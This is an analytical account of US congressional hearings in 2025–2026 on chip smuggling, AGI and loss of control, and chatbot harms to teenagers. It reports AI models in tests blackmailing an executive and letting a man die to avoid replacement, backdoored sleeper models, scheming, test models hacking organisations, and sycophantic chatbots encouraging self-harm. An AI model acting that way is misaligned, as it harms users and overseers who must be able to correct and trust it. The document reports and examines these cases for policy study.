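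The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The mechanism could be an inspection, a company's own declaration or a signal from the chip. One kind of location check sends a message to the chip from a computer in a known place and times the reply:

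maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The chip also needs a secret key, so that another machine cannot send a reply for it.

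The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that in technical discussions outside the hearing room, Nvidia's staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

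In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) noted that the bill allows "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so a company could move its chips before inspectors arrive. Understanding this weakness requires no engineering knowledge. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objected that the deadlines were too long.

Even a perfect location check would not prevent remote access. A developer in Beijing could train a model on a chip in Malaysia, and the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia.

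## The June 2025 House hearing on AGI and loss of control

On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on China spent part of a morning discussing what might happen if people lost control of AGI. Nobody had said "AGI" aloud at the Senate Commerce hearing seven weeks earlier. The select committee cannot send bills to the House floor. It had announced that it would examine how America could "outpace authoritarian regimes" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), lists sixteen members as present. Fourteen of them spoke, and the hearing lasted 100 minutes.

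Three witnesses testified. Jack Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Mark Beall, of the advocacy group the AI Policy Network, had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Thomas Mahnken ran a defence think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments.

### Two races that need different policies

Beall told the committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. In his blunter written statement, Beall (2025) said that the superintelligence race could not be won, "only survived", and that a treaty might be necessary. He left both points out of his spoken testimony, in which he suggested a "narrow dialogue" with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.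 In a talk published as *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he warned that "conflating these races invites catastrophe".

The two dangers justify different policies. If the danger is that China will build the strongest AI first, every American delay helps China, and the United States risks conceding something in talks with Beijing. Building it first offers no protection if any developer could lose control of its system. In that case, hurrying leaves less time for testing, and both countries have a reason to agree on limits.

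Measures such as chip controls, government testing and better protection of model weights serve both aims. The aims conflict when Congress has to decide whether a failed test should stop a release, whether AI should do AI research, or whether to negotiate with China. Senators argued over a pause for much the same reason in September 2026.

Beall offered a way to reconcile the two. What matters in a race, he said, is relative speed, so America could take more care if it also slowed China down:

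American lead = current lead + Chinese delay − American delay

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's R1 was about six months behind the best American models when it was released. If, for illustration, chip controls delayed Chinese developers by another six months, American companies could spend nine months on safety and still be three months ahead. But nine months might not be enough, and American companies would still be racing each other. Chinese developers would also reach the same point three months later, perhaps without the same precautions, which is why Beall wanted the option of talks.

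Clark called winning the race "necessary, but not sufficient". Mahnken worried more about going too slowly, and suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks. No member questioned this, though it was wrong. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists had met in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval.

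### Krishnamoorthi and *The Matrix*

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the ranking member, raised loss of control in his scripted opening statement, before any witness spoke. He used posters and two videos. One video was a clip he attributed to *The Matrix*, which he said showed humanity fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the clip was not from that film.

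Krishnamoorthi defined AGI as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". This was a fair definition for a general audience, and close to OpenAI's, which also includes autonomy. But he then said China was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". An AI system that spies on Americans for the Chinese government is under somebody's control, unlike the army in the film. He had conflated hostile use of AI with loss of control over it, two dangers that Beall separated a few minutes later.

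In his conclusion, he said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. Mowshowitz agreed that this was common sense, but pointed out that nobody knew how to make AGI do either.

Krishnamoorthi asked about an experiment Anthropic had published the week before. In his account, an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it, and let him die when it had the chance. This was broadly right, though Alex was a role Anthropic had given to existing models. Clark replied that the company put its models into "edge-case scenarios" and studied what they did. "So the answer is yes," Krishnamoorthi said, and Clark confirmed it.

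Krishnamoorthi's question was prepared, but he followed up by insisting on a plain answer. He understood that a model might harm people to avoid being replaced. He did not pursue the answer because his time was up and he was due at another committee.

### The No Adversarial AI Act

Krishnamoorthi and the chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, also used the hearing to announce a bill to restrict Chinese AI in government. U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) lists Darin LaHood of Illinois and Ritchie Torres of New York, who both spoke that morning, as its other sponsors. The bill would give a federal council 60 days to list AI made by foreign adversaries, and the list would become public within 180 days. MeriTalk reported that the bill would bar agencies from buying or using AI from companies such as DeepSeek without approval from Congress and the White House budget office.

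Krishnamoorthi justified the bill by showing DeepSeek's privacy policy, which says the company stores data in China. That is a good reason to ban the app but not the model, a distinction Representative Mike Kennedy had made in April. Later in the hearing, Neal Dunn of Florida brought out a better reason for the bill by asking about hidden behaviour in the model.

The bill went to the House Oversight Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *No Adversarial AI Act*, shows no progress beyond that. Krishnamoorthi tried again in August with an amendment to add the ban to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*). The defence act that became law in December 2025 contained narrower bans. According to Kraus (2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*), the act bars DeepSeek's models from the Defense Department and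 effectively bans its app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

### Dunn on blackmail and sleeper agents

Clark had described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in the real world.

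Dunn had read about the test in Clark's newsletter. He was unsure of the model's name but had noticed that it used damaging information without checking it. He asked whether he should worry that his own computer might use his banking data against him, "and if not, why not?"

Clark told Dunn not to worry, because AI companies do this research and publish it. Dunn then asked whether a model could behave one way for six months and differently afterwards. Clark said it could, and that Anthropic's research had shown that a developer could train a model to seem harmless until it received a trigger word. He said one of the company's teams would need about a month to test a model for this. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

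Dunn's sleeper question was the best follow-up of the hearing. Clark's reassurance depended on tests, and Dunn asked whether a model could pass a test and still be dangerous. He may have prepared the question in advance, but it exposed the weakness in Clark's answer. However, both men discussed the problem only in Chinese AI, although Anthropic had demonstrated it in its own models.

### Moran on automated AI research

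Nathaniel Moran of Texas explained that nobody writes a modern AI system's rules one by one, because "the system itself effectively writes the rules". He said AI would soon do its own research and development, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how America could "best harness" automated AI research while making sure that Chinese systems did not develop the same ability. Mowshowitz described this question as being about strategic surprise, but that phrase does not appear in the transcript.

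The question was probably scripted, but Moran's explanation was sound, and he was the only member to raise the subject. Clark told him that nobody would want a model that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor. Clark also said the intelligence agencies urgently needed resources to find out whether Chinese models could do AI research.

Clark's written testimony already contained some evidence on that. Anthropic had asked several models to speed up the training of another AI model:

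| Who did the task | Median speed-up |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, updated May 2025 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, October 2024 | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | 400% |

On this one task, an American model had already achieved half the improvement that a skilled engineer did, while DeepSeek's had achieved far less. No member mentioned these results, which made automated AI research a more immediate question for American companies than for Chinese ones.

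Moran then asked Beall to name the red line America could not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AGI-level system can "build itself and build its successors". He did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he absolutely agreed, compared the moment to America's emergence as a superpower, and ended with "We have to win this race". A minute earlier, he had asked how America could harness the same ability. Moran understood the idea of automated AI research but missed that the danger Beall described also applied to American systems.

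### Tokuda on loss of control by any country

Jill Tokuda of Hawaii came closest to Beall's idea of a shared danger. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether this could have global consequences no matter how well America managed its own. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with.

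Tokuda was almost certainly reading a prepared question. She said Beall's testimony made clear that superintelligence was an "existential" threat. Beall had used that word in his written statement but not in his opening remarks, so she or her staff had read the statement. The question depends on understanding that an uncontrolled system would threaten people in every country, including the one that built it.

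But Tokuda had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should pay for infrastructure. She ran out of time and asked for replies in writing. Clark's written answers, submitted in September, respond to questions from Seth Moulton of Massachusetts and from Haley Stevens of Michigan, who is not listed as present. They include no questions from Tokuda, and none from the other two about loss of control.

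### Johnson and Moulton on the conflict

Dusty Johnson of South Dakota stated the conflict most directly: "Safety and speed are conflicting values." He asked Clark how much getting safety right would reduce America's chance of winning. Clark compared AI to cars, which he said sell better because they have airbags and seat belts. He said Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off.

The comparison explains why customers will pay for a reliable chatbot, but not why a company would hold back a powerful system that its rivals were about to build. Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark, then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down. Mahnken agreed "absolutely." Johnson had listened carefully and followed up well, but he treated safety only as a possible obstacle to winning and never asked what winning would be worth if the winner lost control of its AI.

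Later, Ro Khanna of California asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory checks by outsiders. Clark replied that this illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible". He had told Johnson that he did not see such a trade-off, but nobody pointed this out. Mowshowitz thought Clark should have answered yes to Khanna's question.

Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken could not say which rules it should contain, so Moulton asked what the first steps would be. Mahnken suggested leading America's allies. Beall named three subjects for such an agreement: the effect of AI on the nuclear balance, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Nobody mentioned that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear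 weapons.

Moulton saw that winning the race would not be enough, but he thought the danger came almost entirely from China. He told the witnesses that American companies were already following norms on their own. Clark later advised him in writing to tighten chip controls, speed up national security agencies' use of AI and give the government's testing centre a permanent basis in law, none of which involved talking to China.

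### The questions that stayed with competition

The other members asked mainly about chips, energy, jobs and China. Most of their questions appear to have been prepared.

| Member | Question | Answer | What the member did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar | How important is it to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies? | Beall: critical, and smugglers had moved more than 100,000 the year before | Asked Clark how to sell chips abroad safely |
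| André Carson | How can AI be used in information warfare? | Clark: for propaganda on a large scale, so companies should share incident reports | Ended his turn |
| Darin LaHood | Would a patchwork of state AI laws slow America down? | Beall: yes, but the public wants federal guardrails | Asked Clark about a middle ground |
| Ritchie Torres | Is the Manhattan Project the right comparison? | Clark: partly, because America needs the energy and chips at home | Used the energy point to attack cuts to clean-energy tax credits |
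| Ashley Hinson | What are the biggest espionage threats? | Beall: close the cloud loophole and decide which models are too dangerous to publish | Ended her turn |
| Shontel Brown | Which workers are most at risk? | Clark: AI is used most in programming and paperwork, and mainly helps workers so far | Called for apprenticeships and training |
| Zach Nunn | Is America ready for an AI-accelerated cyberattack? | Mahnken talked about Chinese overconfidence instead | Agreed with him and promoted a bill |

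Torres said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. That assumes the country can control superintelligence, which Beall had questioned an hour earlier. Others had made the same assumption more openly. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports that a member of a congressional advisory commission, when asked about loss of control, acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had AGI than China's.

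Torres defended the tax credits by citing almost the same figure for clean energy's share of new generating capacity that Senator Bernie Moreno had complained about in May.

Hinson misread one policy, the repeal of the AI diffusion rule. She praised the repeal as a return to a more "protective posture", but the rule had capped chip exports to most countries, so repealing it made policy less protective.

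### Clark's forecast, eighteen months later

Clark gave the most specific forecast. He said it might be possible to build "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. He told LaHood to expect it in about 18 months, but told Moulton "single-digit years", and told Tokuda that a conversation about its effects on society could wait three or four years. No member asked him to reconcile these answers.

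Khanna came closest, with two short follow-ups about who would design the government's safety tests and by when. Clark said the tests should ideally be ready within a year. On Clark's timetable, that would have left Congress about six months before powerful AI arrived to decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

Clark's forecast was about right for mathematics, given the long-standing problems AI had solved by early December 2026. No company had a system that clearly matched the best people across most fields, but the period his forecast covered had not yet ended. Beall had said only that superintelligence might come within several years, and it is too early to check that.

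Clark's reassurance about safety has held up less well. He told the committee that America could manage the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions "at home", but not in China. In August 2026, Rep. Casar's office (2026) sent a letter asking for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies because test models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations. Both developers were American, and their models had taken unintended actions against real targets, though they had not blackmailed anyone to avoid replacement. Krishnamoorthi's proposed ban on releasing unsafe AI would not have stopped a model that escaped during testing.

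### Whether the hearing was a turning point

Several people who follow AI policy thought the hearing showed an important change. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that such awareness would have been unthinkable months earlier. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025), posted two days after the hearing, argued that the range of acceptable opinion in Washington was changing fast.

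Mowshowitz was less impressed. He thought some of the questions were excellent but most of the talk was rhetoric about beating China, and he concluded, "It's a start." Transformer was also cautious. It noted that there had been a similar burst of interest in spring 2023 and that its own optimism might be wishful thinking.

Wildeford's claim is hard to accept given the Senate hearing of July 2023, where Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified at length about keeping control of AI. The House Oversight Committee had also received evidence on the subject before this hearing. On 5 June, Representative Scott Perry entered a report on AI "scheming", meaning the hidden pursuit of unintended goals, by the research group Apollo into the record of that committee's hearing *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

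Only four of the fourteen select committee members who spoke (Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran) directly raised the possibility of AI acting against its developers or escaping their control. In the press, Export Compliance Daily's *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls* (2025) treated the hearing as a story about chips, while Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* led with Johnson's question.

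Two days later, Moolenaar sent the Commerce Department an eight-part plan that was also about competition. The plan, set out in the House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025), would keep at least 51% of America's advanced computing power at home and require companies to train all frontier models there. He warned that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but none of the eight parts dealt with loss of control.

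A later survey, *What Washington Says About AGI*, suggests that interest in AGI remained rare. It used one AI model to collect the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score them. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, including Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda and Moran, although Tokuda's rating rested on very few statements. The scores are noisy, and they measure what members say in public, not how they vote.

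The best evidence for a lasting change is the December 2025 defence act. Kraus reports that it created a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced systems, including AGI, and develop policies to reduce their risks. That goes further than anything Congress had enacted on AGI before the hearing, though there is no evidence that the hearing caused it.

The select committee returned to competition on 16 April 2026, at a hearing on Chinese efforts to obtain American AI. Dmitri Alperovitch told members, "We are in a race" (*Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, 2026). The same day, members of another House panel discussed their fears of destruction at a roundtable, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Min's office.

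## The September 2025 Senate hearing on chatbot harms to teenagers

On 16 September 2025, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from three parents about chatbots that their teenage sons had used. Its chair, Josh Hawley, had pressed Microsoft in 2023 about letting children use its chatbot. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists seven senators as present. Hawley had invited Meta and other companies, but none sent anyone.

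Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son started using ChatGPT for homework, came to confide in it, and died by suicide in April 2025. A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe said that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself and turned him against his family. He was living in a treatment centre. All three families were suing the companies, which did not testify at the hearing.

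The other witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tests technology for families, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

Torney and Prinstein traced harmful replies to training data, which includes internet forums that encourage self-harm and eating disorders. This explains how a model can produce such text, but not why it would agree with a distressed teenager instead of challenging him.

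The second stage of training, in which a model learns from people's ratings, explains more. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In a simplified form:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ

p is the share of raters who prefer the agreeable answer, and k is how hard the training pushes the model towards high ratings. In an invented example, a model agrees with users half the time before training, 60% of raters prefer agreement, and k is 4. Training raises the odds of agreement from 1 to about 5, so the model agrees about 84% of the time. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter users.

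In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The company said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem. Raine's son had used an earlier version, but the episode was public well before the hearing.

### Long conversations, memory and role-play

OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations. A model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so hundreds of earlier messages can make it depart from behaviour it learned mostly from shorter examples.

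Length would matter even if the safeguards never weakened:

chance of at least one unsafe reply = 1 − (chance that each reply is safe)ⁿ

If each reply independently has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 1,000 is about 63%. A test of a few short exchanges will probably miss the problem.

Memory adds to a user's attachment to a chatbot. The software saves notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations, so the chatbot seems to know the person. These notes can also bring back a subject the user had stopped discussing. Torney said that in his organisation's tests, Meta's chatbot returned to suicide and eating disorders without the user raising them again.

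In role-play, the model follows instructions to stay in character. Advice to call a helpline would interrupt the story, so the model is often more likely to reply in character. It may also treat a real statement of despair as part of the plot. Garcia said that when her son confided in the chatbot, it never told him it was not human.

Prinstein explained that a companion chatbot that always agrees affects teenagers strongly because they are unusually sensitive to social feedback. They also learn empathy and compromise partly through minor conflicts with friends, and such a chatbot gives them no practice at handling conflict.

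### What age checks can do

Before the hearing, OpenAI said it was developing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and technology to keep them off the adult version, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots* (2025). A company can ask users their age, require an identity document or face scan, or estimate age from how someone uses the product. Teenagers can lie about their age, and checking documents or faces means collecting sensitive data.

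Software that estimates users' ages will mistake some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. If 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90% of them but misclassifies 5% of adults, it would miss 10 teenagers and put 45 adults in the teenage version.

An age check also does not make the adult version safer. Raine told the senators that he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son.

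### What the senators asked

Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut came closest to identifying the cause, recognizing that the fault lay in how the product behaved and not just in what users chose to discuss. He described the fault as "a product that is overly sympathetic to the user." He asked the experts how anyone could release a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, and added, "Does that happen on purpose?" Torney replied that the guardrails did not work and that the systems were designed to agree with users.

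Blumenthal then compared the missing safeguards to car brakes and concluded that they were not that difficult to build. Prinstein agreed. Companies could have done more, but carmakers can test brakes against a known standard, while no developer knew how to guarantee a language model's replies. The comparison better supported Blumenthal's argument for product liability, which returned in 2026 when AI agents hacked other companies.

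Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota pointed out that ChatGPT had referred Raine's son to a suicide hotline several times and then continued the harmful conversation. She asked Raine what developers should do instead. The detail came from his written testimony, but she saw that the software had detected the danger and responded inadequately. She also told Torney that chatbots often say what users want to hear. He called them "mirrors", and she moved on without asking why they behave that way.

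Hawley asked Torney whether the companies had "a deliberate strategy" to "farm engagement". He had good evidence of deliberate choice at Meta, whose leaked guidelines had allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. But he told Garcia and Doe, whose sons had used Character.AI, that it was a different company with "the same policy", without showing any Character.AI policy. Hawley also said Character.AI had offered Doe $100. She accepted this when he asked, but in her opening statement she had described a contract that capped the company's liability at $100.

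Near the end of the hearing, Hawley suggested that companies should not train models on material about suicide that could harm children. Removing such text might help, but a model also needs examples of distress to recognise it. Hawley did not ask the experts about this tradeoff. He said that opening the courts to victims was easier than rewriting an algorithm.

Durbin asked mainly about warning signs. All three parents described a son who had withdrawn from the family. Durbin's questions were useful to parents watching at home but showed little about his grasp of the technology. Like Hawley, he wanted to let victims sue, because he thought companies would change if harm cost them money.

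Katie Britt of Alabama asked what happens when teenagers replace human relationships with chatbots, then asked about the long-term effect. Prinstein said this needed much more research. Britt then let each witness name one change they wanted. Raine said ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political topics and could do the same with suicide. He was right that a stricter rule was possible, but users had found ways around every model's refusals, and a flat refusal could also turn away someone looking for help.

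Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee spent most of her turn attacking Meta, gave out her office phone number twice and threatened a subpoena. Her one question was about "the unwillingness of social media to address any of this". Peter Welch of Vermont had missed the testimony. He thanked the parents and asked no questions.

### Where the social media comparison holds

Every senator except Durbin, who talked about tobacco instead, connected the harm to social media or to the laws that govern it, much as most senators had in 2023. The comparison with social media fits several parts of the problem, since parents cannot watch every conversation, companies benefit when users return, and designers choose features that encourage them to. The two products also overlap at Meta, which put its chatbot inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook.

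The comparison with social media explains the cause of the harm less well, since a chatbot writes its own text, as Gary Marcus had pointed out in 2023. Blumenthal said the business model was to keep more children online for more advertisers, but ChatGPT carried no advertisements in September 2025. The company also pays for the computing power behind every reply, so it can lose money on a heavy user with a fixed subscription. Companies may still want users to become attached, because attachment brings subscribers, investors and data, but training on users' ratings can be enough to make a chatbot flatter them. Limits on notifications or endless scrolling would not reduce that flattery.

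Prinstein told Klobuchar that the trouble with AI was programming that keeps teenagers engaged and tricks them into believing that chatbots are human. "It's not the content," he said. Klobuchar then moved on to whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

Ambrose (2026) argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many later bills mistakenly copied age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media policy. Ambrose wrote for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose donors include technology companies. The criticism is fair where a bill does not address the model's behaviour, but a ban on companion chatbots for minors would at least reduce their exposure to it.

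### How often harm occurs

No senator asked aloud how often chatbots harm teenagers. Senators instead repeated Torney's figure that three in four teenagers were using AI companions. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), published the day before, reported that 72% had used one "at least once". Britt restated the figure as three out of four children "utilizing" them. Even the correct figure measures only use, and most users may come to no harm.

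To estimate the harm, researchers would need a comparison:

additional cases = users × (rate with chatbots − rate without them)

Some teenagers who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already at risk, and chatbots may have helped a few. The parents' testimony showed that the failures could be terrible, but three families' cases could not show how often they happen. Garcia told the senators that her son's case was not rare or isolated, and nobody asked the experts what data would show whether she was right.

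No senator asked how companies train models to please users either, although the Federal Trade Commission had just demanded that seven providers explain how they built, tested and made money from their chatbots. Chris Coons of Delaware, who was absent, asked in writing what stopped outsiders from testing the products. Torney replied in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025) that the companies' terms of service created legal uncertainty for researchers. That uncertainty makes it harder to answer both questions the senators left out.

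### The House hearing of November 2025

On 18 November, a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee questioned two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford. No parents testified. Rev's unofficial transcript, *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, shows members asking more directly about the causes and frequency of harm than senators had in September.

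The chair, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, is a doctor. He described a suicidal teenager talking to a chatbot that was built to be agreeable but also had safeguards, and asked how the safeguards could override the agreeableness. The scenario was clearly prepared, but it described the conflict accurately. Torous replied that chatbots work by probability, so nobody could guarantee they were perfectly safe, and that guardrails tended to disappear in conversations lasting days or months.

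Troy Balderson of Ohio asked how common "AI psychosis" was. Wei said it was not a clinical diagnosis, that the rates were mostly unknown, and that chatbots might be causing delusions or only making them worse. Torous said OpenAI had reported in October that more than a million people a week, about 0.15% of its users, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicide planning. That figure indicates how many people at risk use ChatGPT but doesn't measure how many it harms.

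Wei also brought test results, which the table lists alongside a result Torney had given the Senate. The results come from different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Who or what responded | Situation | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | Suicidal or delusional statements | 93% |
| AI chatbots | Suicidal or delusional statements | About 60% to 80% |
| Chatbots marketed for therapy | Crises | About 50% |
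| General-purpose chatbots | Teenagers' mental health emergencies | 83% |
| AI companions | Teenagers' mental health emergencies | 22% |
| Meta AI | Obvious references to suicide from teenage test accounts | About 20% |

Randy Weber of Texas first asked the witnesses how long they spent with chatbots each day. When Torous mentioned simulations, Weber asked what they were and whether anyone checked the different replies to the same question. Torous said his team ran some tests millions of times, and warned that many researchers let another language model grade the results. Weber compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse. His follow-up questions elicited more information about testing than any exchange in the Senate had.

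The experts disagreed about how promising the technology was. Wei cited a study in which a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced depression by about half, although the comparison group received no treatment. Torous said no well-designed, replicated research showed that any chatbot making mental health claims meaningfully improved patients' outcomes. Both statements can be true, because a single promising trial does not meet Torous's standard of replicated research.

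They also disagreed about warnings. Torous thought a permanent reminder that the user was talking to a bot would be easy to add and worth having. King said people ignored such notices, and Wei doubted that they would help someone who already believed the AI was a god. Wei said reliable age checks needed biometric data. King preferred California's approach, in which parents set a child's age on the device. Torous objected that an age check only put "a wall around something that we're terrified of".

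Paul Tonko of New York asked which chatbot design features encouraged addiction and whether companies could build them differently. King said OpenAI had tried to reduce flattery when it moved to GPT-5, and many users had complained. Her answer was the best evidence at either hearing that training can change how much a chatbot flatters users and that companies have a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

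Kim Schrier of Washington, a paediatrician, doubted that a teenager would leave a trusted chatbot to call a stranger on a hotline. She also saw that software that searches for keywords would miss a question that only hinted at suicide. Gary Palmer of Alabama was less accurate. He treated it as common knowledge that phones listen to conversations to choose advertisements, a popular belief with little evidence. He spent most of his turn on recordings instead of chatbots.

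House members had the advantage of meeting two months after the senators, with more published data and witnesses who studied the technology. The Senate hearing had a different purpose, and its testimony created more pressure for a law.

### The GUARD Act and its rivals

Two days after the Senate hearing, Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in November 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, ten months after Raine's son died.

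Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the hearing. According to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, the bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly offer minors a chatbot that engages in sexually explicit conduct or encourages suicide, self-injury or violence.

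The ban follows Torney's advice, and the disclosures follow Prinstein's. Neither requires companies to make their models less flattering, though the threat of prosecution might push them to. Their effect also depends on what counts as a companion, since Raine's son first used the chatbot for homework help.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Koch, 2026). Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the parents had urged senators to act and planned to attend the vote. The bill appears to have gone no further by early December 2026.

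Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act, days before the committee vote, and John Curtis and Adam Schiff followed with another, the SAFE KIDS Act, in June. The House passed its own package on children's online safety on 29 June. In August a Senate committee approved four bills, some of them covering chatbots, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators considered the House package "toothless". The four included the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blumenthal had suggested at the 2025 hearing as one place to put rules for chatbots.

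States moved faster than Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. In June, New York's legislature passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that companies were trying to word the definitions in state rules so that some of their main products would be exempt.

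## House sessions on AI capabilities and cyberattacks, September 2025 to June 2026

On 17 September 2025, the day after the bereaved parents testified in the Senate, six members of a House Oversight subcommittee met to discuss where AI was heading. Three House committees held four more sessions over the next nine months, while AI models got much better at attacking computer systems. Several members attended more than one of the five sessions, so readers can compare what they said as the evidence changed.

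### Short and long timelines, September 2025

The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said some experts thought "artificial general intelligence or the singularity" was a few years away, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all. She summarized the disagreement fairly but treated AGI and the singularity as the same thing.

Mace then asked Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, to define the singularity, according to the House Oversight Committee's official transcript, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). Hammond said it could mean the point beyond which nobody can predict the future, or the point at which AI systems build their own successors. Mace immediately took up the second meaning and asked what it would take for AI to create its own AI.

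When Mace asked Hammond about his biggest concern, he said people might lose control, either of the systems themselves or of powerful capabilities that spread too quickly for institutions to adapt. Mace took this to mean AI that could hack every system and power grid at once. Her example fit the second risk, but she did not return to the possibility of losing control of the systems themselves.

John McGuire of Virginia spoke soon afterwards and wrongly told Hammond that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026. Mace had attributed that date to Elon Musk, and Hammond had called it "pretty aggressive" and said he expected something like it within the decade. McGuire was asking for very short answers and moved straight on to another witness, so nobody corrected him. He later told Hammond that he had a lot to learn.

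Eric Burlison of Missouri, who called AI one of his favorite topics, understood the idea of automated AI research. He read out a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make. Burlison then asked about recent examples of AI improving itself and entered an article on Google's AlphaEvolve into the record. His quotation stopped just before Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

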